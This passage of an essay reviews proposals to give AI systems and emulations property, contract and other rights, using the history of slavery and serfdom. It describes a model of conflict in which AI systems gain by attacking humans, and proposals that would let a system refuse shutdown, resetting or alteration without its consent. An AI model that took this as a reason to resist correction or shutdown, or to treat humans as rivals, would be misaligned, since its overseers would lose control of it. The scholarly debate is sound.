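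If an em defaulted on a loan, the outcome would depend on the collateral. If the lender could seize the em's saved copies and run them as he pleased, he would have all the powers of an owner, and the em would have become a slave as people did in antiquity when they pledged themselves for a loan. Legal freedom would protect the em only if the law prohibited that pledge.

### Economic rights for AI systems

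Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, applies the history of unfree labor to AI systems as capable as people. Goldstein and Salib expect such systems to have some goals of their own and propose giving them the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue those who harm them.

They argue that unfree labor lowers effort, discourages invention, puts people in the wrong jobs and weakens legal accountability. One study they cite found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39 to 86 percent and its total output by nearly 18 percent. They also point out that private plots on about 3 percent of the Soviet Union's sown land produced 40 to 60 percent of its food.

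The evidence is weaker for effort than for the rest. Soviet farms differed from private plots in many ways besides coercion, and cotton planters got more work out of slaves than free people chose to do afterward. All of this evidence also comes from masters and officials who measured badly. Goldstein and Salib reply that AI systems would be harder and more expensive to monitor and punish than people. For ems, at least, trials on copies suggest the opposite. Their argument about jobs seems stronger, because an owner can't learn from surveillance which work an em would have found for itself.

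They accept that unfree labor was often immensely profitable for those who controlled it. An AI company would therefore lose by granting the rights they propose, even though society would gain, so a legislature would have to impose them and they would not be concessions in Barzel's sense. In their illustration, AI systems end up consuming half of all resources, so humans come out ahead once faster growth has made the economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. That would take about 72 years if rights raised annual growth from 3 to 4 percent, and eight years if they raised it from 10 to 20 percent.

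Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI companies could receive a share of their systems' earnings to preserve the incentive to build them. The size of the share would be crucial, because a company that took everything above running costs would leave its system in the same position as the em with a debt of 600.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the same rights would make conflict less likely. In their model, humans and AI systems each get 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A promise not to switch the systems off would not help much, because humans would give something up by keeping it and the systems would expect them to break it. Trade benefits both sides, and if each exchange is worth 3 to each of them, 1,667 exchanges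 are worth more than a successful attack.

They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but if discounting is heavy enough, no number of exchanges will suffice. If each exchange is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. Daily trade would meet this condition at interest rates below roughly 24 percent a year, but yearly trade would fail it at almost any rate.

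Salib and Goldstein also accept that their argument fails if human labor loses its value, though they expect comparative advantage to preserve some of that value for a long time. Guive Assadi tries not to depend on the value of human labor, and in the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) he identifies this as the main difference between his proposal and theirs. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that AI systems with property would hesitate to seize anyone else's because each would fear being next. That fear is plausible among owners of similar strength, but it did not stop slaveholders, who fiercely defended their own property while taking everything from people they had put outside the law.

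Other critics think these rights would give AI systems too much. The Future of Life Institute cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that the world's most successful corporations might have no humans behind them, yet lobby politicians and sue people. Several prominent figures fear that rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon reply that American law could require an off-switch even for AI systems it recognized as natural persons, as long as switching one off preserved its state. They compare this to quarantine.

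The rights of a corporation might give too little protection, because a government can dissolve any corporation it has created. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has remarked that corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder". *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes much broader rights, including a right to be free of any interference the system has not agreed to. That right would prohibit an em's owner from resetting it or altering its response to fear without its consent.

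A contributor to the discussion *AI welfare vs. AI rights* objects that economic rights would most help the most capable systems, and that freedom from torture matters more than the freedom to start a business. The history of slavery supports this objection, since skilled slaves had the most to bargain with. If an em sorted invoices and its owner could check every keystroke, a law against hurting it would help it far more than the right to negotiate its wages.
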